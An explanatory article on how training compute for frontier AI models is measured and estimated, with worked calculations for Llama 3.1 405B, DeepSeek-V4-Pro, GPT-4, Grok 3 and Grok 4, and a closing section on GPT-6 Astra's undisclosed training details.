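# Growth in frontier training compute since 2023: how many FLOP the largest models use and how fast the figure is rising

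## What training compute is and how its growth is stated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. Researchers write the totals in shorthand, so 2e25 means 2 × 10^25. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3e23 operations. GPT-4, also from OpenAI and released in March 2023, took roughly 2e25, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5e26. The last two figures are outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of AI models. Epoch AI also says that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their compute, and Epoch AI has a figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database.

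### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Many chips fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single step. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, counts that step as two FLOP because chip makers do the same when they state chip speeds. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster runs. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in 24 hours by a machine running at 10^15 operations per second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this as 8.64e19 FLOP.

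A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, its weights and biases. A language model takes in text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word by simple arithmetic. During training the computer passes tokens through the model, measures how far off its predictions of the next token were, and nudges the parameters to reduce the error. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out the nudges, costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

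training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula holds for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (the "experts"), so the parameter count in the formula has to include just the active ones, those a given token passes through. *Trinity Large*, an openly released model, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3e24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1e25 FLOP (calculated here), about 31 times too much.

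Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data in bulk. This phase has traditionally used most of the compute. Post-training follows, and includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts six FLOP per parameter per token for pre-training and for fine-tuning. It counts eight for reinforcement learning, because the model must first generate the text it learns from, and ten if the method also runs a reference copy of the model over that text. Epoch AI defines training compute as the sum of pre-training and fine-tuning compute, which excludes the developer's experiments and failed runs.

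### Number formats

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. A shorter format is less precise but lets a chip built for it perform more operations per second. Developers typically trained models in 32 bits before 2019, then moved to 16, and some now do part of their training in 8.

Epoch AI counts an operation the same in every number format. Its guide gives 32-bit and 16-bit formats as examples, but the rule as worded also covers 8-bit ones. For some older models, the relevant operations were on whole numbers, so it counts those instead. Counting this way works well for measuring how much training a model received, because parameters times tokens gives the same total in any format, but it is less suited to questions about hardware and electricity. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold reduction in the power needed for a given amount of training compute to lower-precision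 formats, so some of the growth in FLOP has come from reducing the power each operation needs.

### Why researchers track it

The interest in compute goes back to scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. When compute is used optimally, ten times as much lowers the loss by about 11% (arithmetic from their exponent of 0.05). They concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models, with a tenfold increase supporting 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this,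 they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that others have since reproduced the equal-proportions result, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the quality of the data. Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's quality, since Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount but performed clearly differently. Epoch AI nonetheless calls it the best available predictor of broad capabilities, and estimated in a May 2024 study that about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models came from scale.

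### Converting growth rates

"5x a year" means that training compute multiplies by five every twelve months. The same rate can be stated as a doubling time of 5.2 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 5) or as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year (log₁₀ 5). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, shows all three for frontier language models since 2020. The table converts common growth rates between these forms. Its figures for 5x come from the dashboard, and the rest are calculated.

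| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over three years | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 64x | 1,024x |
| 4.4x | 5.6 months | 0.64 | 85x | 1,649x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125x | 3,125x |
| 7x | 4.3 months | 0.85 | 343x | 16,807x |

Doubling times make growth rates look closer together than they are. The doubling times for 4x and 5x annual growth differ by less than a month, yet after five years the faster trend is about three times as high. Rounding adds to the problem. Epoch AI describes growth of 4.4x a year, for the broad run of AI models since 2010, as a doubling "roughly every six months", but doubling exactly every six months would be growth of 4x a year.

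### What counts as the frontier

A growth rate also depends on which models it includes. "The frontier" can mean the largest training run to date, the top 5 or top 10 models by training compute at the time of their release, or one company's best model. Epoch AI's May 2024 study and the September 2025 edition of its database page use the top 10, but another edition of that page, the "frontier model" field in its records and the trend on its dashboard use the top 5.

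This inconsistency has little effect on the estimated growth rate. When Epoch AI varied the cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 for models from 2010 to May 2024, the fitted rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. Widening the sample beyond the frontier has a larger effect. The rate over the same years was 4.1x for all "notable" models, a category that also includes highly cited or historically important systems of any size.

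Growth rates for single companies are less stable. The same study estimates that training compute grew 4.9x a year for Google DeepMind's top models and 7.1x for Meta's, both with wide intervals. For OpenAI, the estimate is 5.3x across its top models but 10.9x for the flagship GPT series alone. The GPT figure is based on five models and has a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, and Epoch AI does not rely on it. A series made only of record-setting models has a similar weakness. It gains a data point only when a model beats the record, so one bad estimate at either end can change the slope a great deal.

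Regulators mostly use a fixed compute threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first to reach. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above it by June 2025. A fixed threshold doesn't measure how fast the largest training runs are growing, and as they grow, it covers more and more models that use far less compute than the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and also examined a threshold that moves with the largest run.

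### How precise the estimates are

Where a developer gives no total, an outsider can count the operations from the model's size and data, multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or infer the compute from the model's scores on tests. Epoch AI grades the results by how far off they could be. Since June 2024 the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals:

| Grade | True value probably within | Typical case | Equivalent at 5x a year (arithmetic) |
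|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or the estimator has to guess only how busy the chips were | 8 months of growth |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | A significant detail is missing, such as the number format | 17 months |
| Speculative | a factor of about 30 | Chip numbers and training time are themselves guesses within a credible range | just over 2 years |

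The factors apply in both directions, so a Confident estimate of 1e25 FLOP means between about 3e24 and 3e25. That range is wide by most standards of measurement, but small compared with the growth in training compute since 2020, which is around 10,000-fold. Estimates for well-documented models are often more precise than their grade implies. For Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI got 7.7e23 FLOP from the chip-hours and 8.4e23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of about 9%. Speculative estimates can place a model in the right era, but they could easily put two models released a year apart in the wrong order.

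Most accounts of recent growth rely on GPT-3, whose training compute is well documented, and GPT-4, whose training compute is highly uncertain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 3.14e23 FLOP. The six-FLOP formula gives 3.15e23. OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated 2e25 FLOP from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and its guide uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate. If both figures are right, training compute grew about 4.5x a year between May 2020 and March 2023. The full Speculative interval for GPT-4, from about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP, gives a calculated growth rate of between 1.3x and 15x a year.

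## Counting operations from published details: Llama 3.1 405B

Counting operations is the most accurate way to estimate training compute, and for most language models it requires only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of the method because Meta published both numbers, along with the layer sizes, the speed of the chips and the hours they ran. An outsider can therefore calculate the total in two ways and compare the results.

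### Where the six comes from

A language model is mostly a stack of matrices. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the product to a running total, so the layer takes 2 × N × M FLOP. Over all the layers, the forward pass therefore takes two FLOP per parameter for each token.

The backward pass involves two calculations at each layer. The first finds how the error would change with each weight, which is needed to adjust the weights. The second finds how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the backward pass through the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that each calculation takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, so together they account for the other four FLOP. The first layer has no layer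 before it and skips the second calculation, but this makes little difference in a model with 126 layers. Adjusting the weights also adds little, because it happens only once per batch, and Llama 3.1 405B's batches grew to 16 million tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the layer sizes needed to check the parameter count. Each layer has about 0.57 billion parameters for attention, which relates each token to others in its context, and 2.62 billion in the feed-forward part. Multiplying by 126 layers and adding 4.2 billion for the input and output matrices gives 405.8 billion (calculated here). The input matrix is a lookup table and does no arithmetic, but it makes up only half a percent of the total.

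The model is dense, so all its parameters count:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.79e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta probably calculated it with the same rule, so the match is better evidence for the inputs than for the method. The figure covers only pre-training. Meta then ran six rounds of post-training, choosing fairly simple techniques over more complex reinforcement learning, but it did not publish how much compute those rounds used.

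### What the rule leaves out

The rule's main omission is the part of attention in which the model scores each token against other tokens in the sequence and takes a weighted sum of them. The rule misses these two steps because neither uses any parameters. The chip maker NVIDIA counts them in its benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B as 12 × layers × model width × sequence length FLOP per token. With 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and the 8,192-token sequences that Meta used for most of the run, this is 2.0e11 FLOP per token, or about 8% of the 2.43e12 that the rule gives. NVIDIA's full count is 9% above the rule's, partly because NVIDIA assumes 16 key-value groups (a detail of the attention layers), while Meta's paper gives 8.

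Even 8% is a high estimate, because NVIDIA's formula counts every pair of tokens in a sequence. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of that work is unnecessary.

The rule could badly underestimate compute for long sequences, because the attention work per token grows in proportion to sequence length. At 131,072 tokens, attention takes 3.2e12 FLOP per token, more than everything the rule counts. Meta avoided most of this computation by training on long sequences only near the end, for about 800 billion tokens, and by lengthening them in six stages. Its paper describes the long-sequence training as following the 15.6 trillion tokens, but doesn't make entirely clear whether the 800 billion are extra. The table assumes that they are and that all of them came at the full length, which overstates the computation. All the table's figures are calculated.

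| Part of pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens, by the rule | 3.79e25 |
| Attention on those tokens, at 8,192 per sequence | 0.32e25 |
| 800 billion further tokens, by the rule | 0.19e25 |
| Attention on those, at 131,072 per sequence | 0.26e25 |
| Total | 4.56e25 |

The total is 20% above the rule's estimate. Halving the two attention rows, to count only the backward-looking half, reduces the excess to 13%. Both differences are well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for even a Confident estimate.

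The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers can instead discard them and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two FLOP per parameter per token, a third more than the rule gives. Meta tuned its memory use so that it could train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputation. Other developers repeat only the steps that take little compute. Estimators usually leave recomputation out on purpose, because it adds work for the chips without training the model any further.

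### Checking the total against GPU-hours

The second way to reach a total is to multiply the chips' running time by the speed they achieved. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page reproduces, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. Meta's paper reports 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip for the main setup with 16,384 chips:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion FLOP/s = 4.44e25 FLOP

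Meta also reports 41% utilization for that setup. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, so calculating from utilization gives a total of 4.5e25 FLOP. Speeds across the paper's three setups ranged from 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which would put the total between 4.2e25 and 4.8e25 FLOP.

The chip-based estimate is 17% higher than the operation count. Lost time may explain some of the gap. In one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, and Meta puts effective training time at "higher than 90%". If the GPU-hours include the stoppages, up to a tenth of those hours were unproductive, and excluding them could lower the estimate to about 4.0e25 FLOP.

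Attention probably explains most of the rest. Meta doesn't say which operations its speed figures include, but they very likely include attention. It reports 380 trillion FLOP/s per chip when training on 131,072-token sequences. If that figure left out attention, the chips would have been running at about 890 trillion FLOP/s, or 90% of their peak, which isn't believable for a cluster of this size. Counting only the half of attention that covers earlier tokens still gives 64%. The fair comparison is therefore with a count that also includes attention, which is at least 4.1e25 FLOP on the same basis. The model card gives a single total of chip-hours for each model, so the hours may also cover some post-training.

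These corrections are large enough to close the gap, though exactly how much each contributes can't be determined from the published figures. Even without them, the two estimates are within 20% of each other. Dividing 3.79e25 by the GPU-hours gives an average of 341 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of peak, well below the 41% Meta reports for the main setup. An outsider who had only the GPU-hours would have had to guess that 35%.

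### Mixture-of-experts models

Only active parameters count in a mixture-of-experts model, and that now matters a great deal because developers have made the active share very small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 384 specialised experts in each layer and sends a token to six of them, plus one that every token uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper, gives 1.6 trillion parameters in total, 49 billion active and 33 trillion training tokens:

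6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens = 9.7e24 FLOP

This matches the figure in Epoch AI's model table. Counting all the parameters would give 3.2e26 FLOP, about 33 times as much, and would wrongly place the run among the largest on record.

Epoch AI grades the estimate only "Likely", meaning within a factor of ten, even though DeepSeek published both inputs. One obvious uncertainty is post-training, which the 9.7e24 FLOP figure leaves out. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them. It would still take a lot of reinforcement learning to change the estimate much, since at eight FLOP per parameter per token, doubling the total would require about 25 trillion tokens (calculated here). Attention is another source of error,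 because DeepSeek trained on sequences of up to a million tokens. The model compresses its record of earlier tokens to reduce the attention computation, but it also has far fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, so the same amount of attention computation would be a larger share of its total.

The estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's planned successor to Llama 3.1 405B, is less certain. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion, and notes that the model was still in training when Meta announced it. Meta described the data for the Llama 4 models as "more than 30 trillion tokens". Multiplying 288 billion by 30 trillion and by six gives 5.2e25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI labels it both high-precision and preliminary, but the second label deserves more weight because the token count describes the overall data mixture, and Behemoth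 may not have trained on all of it. *Llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website, reports that Meta abandoned the model before release because it performed poorly. If so, 5.2e25 FLOP is the size of a planned run that Meta may never have finished.

The hardware figures at least make the plan look feasible. Meta reported 32,000 GPUs running at 390 trillion FLOP/s each while training Behemoth in an 8-bit format. At that speed, 5.2e25 FLOP would take about seven weeks.

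The table shows how much the choice of parameter count changes the compute estimate. The row for Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the 36 trillion tokens that *UberWeb* lists for smaller models in the same series. The products are calculated, and the last column gives Epoch AI's label for each estimate.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP if all counted | Epoch AI's label |
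|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 | 3.8e25 | High-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2e25 | 3.6e26 | High-precision, preliminary |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | 3.2e26 | Likely |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8e24 | 5.1e25 | Likely |

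Active parameters give the right count of operations, but two models with the same count may not gain equally from them, because extra stored parameters can make a model better without adding to its training compute. One commenter in the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* made a rough guess that Behemoth's design made each operation about three times as useful as in a dense model.

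### Which models the method covers

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because a hardware estimate usually depends on a guess about utilization. The developer also knows the parameter and token counts exactly, but outsiders may struggle to get them. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters and see how many are active. The token count isn't in the weights, but companies that release open models often publish it.

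Developers used to publish enough detail about closed models to allow this kind of count. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and FLOP for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, none of which had public weights at the time. By June 2025, Epoch AI could estimate compute from parameters and data for only seven of the 33 models it had identified above 1e25 FLOP. The seven included a few closed models, such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5e25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest of the seven that had been released. The largest of all 33 was xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, which Epoch AI estimated from hardware and training time.

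The split has since widened. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and two days later its flagship, GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates 4.9e24 FLOP for the open model, which it grades Confident, and 6.6e25 for GPT-5, which it grades Speculative. Most of its estimates for later open-weight models are similar to the one for gpt-oss-120b, including 4.2e24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4e24 for GLM-4.7 and 5.8e24 for Kimi K2.5, all from Chinese developers. Most closed models released since mid-2025 have no figure, and neither do some of the newest open ones.

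The models since 2025 with the best-measured training compute are not the largest, and a trend drawn through them alone would wrongly suggest that compute is falling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out 21 months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about a quarter of the compute, or about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4. Yet it performs much better than Llama 3.1 405B, scoring about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the older model 128 and ranks it 162nd of 240, down from third of 67 when it came out. Open models have improved greatly without larger training runs, so their compute is a poor guide to how much the biggest closed developers are using.

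## Working back from chips and time: GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Even when a developer keeps a model's parameter and token counts secret, outsiders often know something about the chips, because a cluster of 100,000 is hard to hide and its owner may want to advertise it. The calculation from there is short:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of running time

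The peak is the speed the chip maker states for a given number format. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose largest version took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. OpenAI didn't state the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

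The example needs only the product of the number of chips and the length of the run, not each figure separately. A hundred chips running for 25 days do the same work as 500 running for five. This helps because developers often don't disclose the running time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) bases its cost formula on chip-hours because they could be estimated more often than training time.

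### Which input is the least certain

The table shows how much each input adds to the uncertainty for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without disclosing any of them. Epoch AI gives low and high estimates (10th and 90th percentiles) for the number of chips and the running time. The chip numbers come from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third-party estimate. The table adds the usual range for utilization and assumes H100 chips working in 16-bit. Its last row and column are calculated.

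| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2e25 | 7.0e26 | 7.6 |

The number of chips contributes the most uncertainty and utilization the least. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the high estimate is only about 3.4 times the low one.

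Not knowing the number format can add another factor of two to the uncertainty, since an H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The uncertainty can be larger for older chips. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100, for which the missing details about number format could change the estimate fourfold.

For the Grok models and GPT-6 Astra, running time is the least certain input, because xAI and OpenAI announced roughly how many chips they had but not how long the chips ran. The size of a cluster is also only an upper limit on how many chips a run used at once.

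### GPT-4

geohot (2023), in *A Really Big Computer*, a blog post by the programmer George Hotz, states that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips for about 90 days and that this comes to 3e25 FLOP. The post gives no source. Epoch AI uses a similar running time: Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives 90 to 100 days.

OpenAI has since confirmed one relevant date. Greg Brockman, its president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 "had finished training in August or so" of 2022. That supports the reported chip type, because Nvidia's next chip, the H100, did not arrive until early 2023. The A100's peak in 16-bit is 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast written before the model's release. With 95 days as the middle of the range for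 running time, Epoch AI's estimate can be reproduced as follows:

25,000 chips × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 33% × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.1e25 FLOP

The 33% utilization rate is worked backward from the 2.1e25 total and does not come from OpenAI. A 90-day run would need 35% to reach that total, and a 100-day run 31%. Hotz's higher total needs 49%, and *GPT-4 Predictions* assumed about 50%. Epoch AI's lower figure looks more realistic, because Meta averaged between 35% and 41% on Llama 3.1 405B two years later, with newer chips and a smaller cluster.

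If the reports about the chips and the running time are right, the total is between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP at 30–50% utilization (calculated here). Most of the remaining doubt is about whether those reports are right. Other guesses put the cluster at 10,000 or 20,000 A100s. At 40% utilization, 10,000 A100s would have done just under 1e25 FLOP in 90 days and needed more than six months to reach 2.1e25.

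Epoch AI labels the estimate "Low-precision" in its June 2025 list of large models. The hardware rules out much of the Speculative interval, which runs from 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 A100s would pass the lower bound in under three days. At 50% utilization it would need nearly five years to reach the upper bound, and Nvidia had launched the A100 only 27 months before GPT-4 finished training. The estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three, but almost everything in the reports would have to be wrong for it to be off by a factor of 30.

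### Grok 3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says more about its hardware than OpenAI did. It built a cluster called Colossus in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, and xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes Grok 3 as having trained there "with 10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". Musk compared it with the company's own previous model. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes him as saying that pre-training took ten times more compute than Grok 2. xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times at the launch, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports.

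Epoch AI drew partly on such statements for its Grok 3 estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP. It puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so the researchers' multiples of 10 to 15 would give 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 for Grok 3. This isn't an independent check on Epoch's estimate, because the Grok 2 figure also depends on statements by xAI and Musk. Llama 3.1 405B's compute is better documented, and ten times that would be 3.8e26 FLOP, though xAI didn't name the models it was comparing against.

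The hardware provides a separate check on the estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP. 100,000 H100s would take 54 days to do that much computation at their full 16-bit speed, or 135 days at 40% utilization (calculated here). xAI launched Colossus in September 2024 and released Grok 3 about five and a half months later, in mid-February 2025. The estimate fits that period if xAI began using most of the cluster for Grok 3 almost immediately and continued to do so. Some independent analysts assume a three-month run at 40% utilization, which comes to 3.1e26 FLOP.

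Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 figure "High-precision", which seems too strong for an estimate made without a published running time. Still, the two totals differ by a factor of only 1.5.

### Grok 4's chip-hours

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Its training compute is harder to estimate because much of the additional compute went into reinforcement learning. xAI said that it used its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It also claimed a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of training, and "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". According to The Information, that comparison was with Grok 3, and xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. xAI's launch presentation indicated that the two models had equal amounts of pre-training.

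Musk went further, describing tenfold increases from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again to Grok 4, for "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. Based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2, that would be 3e27 FLOP.

Colossus could not have performed that many operations in the time available. Grok 4 was released 142 days after Grok 3. Running 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization for that whole period would add 9.7e26 FLOP to Grok 3's 4.6e26, for a ceiling of about 1.4e27 (calculated here). Musk may have been counting the efficiency gain as extra training, or he may have applied the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to the whole run.

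Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels "Speculative", is much lower, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, and it uses that figure to calculate the electricity and cost. It started from what was known about Grok 3's training and assumed how far xAI had scaled it up. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both estimates are significantly uncertain.

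The two figures don't fit together easily:

246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 8.8e26 FLOP at full 16-bit speed

To reach 5e26 FLOP, the chips would have needed to average 57% of their peak, or 565 trillion FLOP/s each. That utilization is above Epoch AI's usual range, and the speed is well above the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reported for its main Llama 3.1 setup. Utilization of 30–50% would give between 2.6e26 and 4.4e26 FLOP for the same chip-hours.

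Reinforcement learning can't explain the high rate, because it normally lowers utilization. In a later comparison of research and training compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumed utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If xAI had split the 246 million hours equally between the two phases, those rates would give a total of only 0.9e26 to 2.4e26 FLOP.

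Training in 8-bit is a better candidate. It doubles the H100's peak, so the same output would be only 29% of the peak. However, xAI hasn't said which format it used, and in the closest precedent, Meta's GPUs ran slightly slower when training Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit than when training Llama 3.1 in 16-bit.

The assumption responsible may instead be in the Grok 3 estimate. If Epoch AI scaled both the hours and the operations up from Grok 3 by the same factor, Grok 3 would have taken 226 million H100-hours, or 94 days on 100,000 chips. Three months is a natural guess for the length of a training run, but performing 4.6e26 FLOP in that time already implies nearly 60% utilization. This is an inference from the published totals, since Epoch AI's explanation doesn't state a utilization rate. If it is right, the hours are too low or the operations too high for both models, unless xAI trained both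 in 8-bit. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, 5e26 FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours, which Colossus could easily have supplied.

### How much of Grok 4 was reinforcement learning

xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" could refer to operations or to chip-time, and in reinforcement learning the two can be far apart. During pre-training, a chip works on all the tokens of a sequence at once. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempts, often tens of thousands of tokens long, and it writes them one token at a time. For every new token the chips must read the model's weights from memory again, and much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle meanwhile. The problem is worse for a model too large for the memory of a single eight-chip server, because the servers must also exchange data at each step.

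Independent analysts have used this to argue for a smaller total of roughly 4e26 FLOP. They estimate about 3e26 FLOP for pre-training, assuming three months on 100,000 H100s. They add about 9e25 for reinforcement learning, assuming the same chip-time at a third to a quarter of the utilization. Some put the utilization at a fifth instead, because xAI charged $3 per million input tokens for Grok 4 and $15 per million output tokens. The price ratio is indirect evidence at best, since prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

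The table compares these readings with the alternatives. The row for equal operations uses Epoch AI's figure of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, and assumes that Grok 4 had the same pre-training as Grok 3 and ten times as much reinforcement learning. All figures are calculated except Epoch AI's totals and the analysts' inputs.

| Reading of xAI's statements | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total FLOP |
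|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 100 times Grok 2 | not stated | not stated | 3e27 |
| Equal operations in both phases | 4.2e26 | 4.2e26 | 8.4e26 |
| Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 4.6e26 (all of Grok 3) | 0.4e26 more than Grok 3 | 5e26 |
| Equal chip-time, utilization a third to a quarter as high | 3e26 | 0.9e26 | 4e26 |
| Equal chip-time, utilization a fifth as high | 3e26 | 0.6e26 | 3.6e26 |

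Under the equal-operations reading, the H100s would have to run at more than 95% of their 16-bit peak for all 246 million H100-hours, so the reading is incompatible with Epoch AI's estimate of the hours. It also conflicts with the low utilization that reinforcement learning usually has.

Epoch AI and the independent analysts disagree less about the compute used for reinforcement learning than about the total. Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is only 4e25 FLOP higher than its total for Grok 3. If both models had the same pre-training, the added reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as Grok 3. The analysts allow more than that for reinforcement learning, but their total is lower because they assume a shorter or less efficient pre-training run.

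The equal-chip-time reading fits the hardware better. Two three-month phases on 100,000 chips total 432 million H100-hours, and 4e26 FLOP in that time implies average utilization of 26%, which is believable for a mix of efficient pre-training and inefficient reinforcement learning. This reading also fits xAI's wording, because a company that pays for chips by the hour has good reason to measure scale in chip-hours. The choice between 4e26 and 5e26 makes little difference to the size of the largest known run. It matters more for judging how much a FLOP count can miss, because on this reading xAI doubled the model's chip-time while adding only about 30% to the operations.

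The make-up of the cluster is a smaller source of error. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s in Colossus by September 2025, along with about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Counting the H200s as H100s doesn't change the estimate, because the H200 has more memory but the same peak speed. The GB200s are much faster, but there is no public evidence that xAI had them in time to do much of Grok 4's training.

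### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has published less about its training than xAI did about Grok 4. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Brockman told Stratechery that this was OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs, and declined to discuss the model's architecture. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives test scores and prices but not training compute. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, notes that the parameter count is also undisclosed, so training compute can't be estimated by counting operations.

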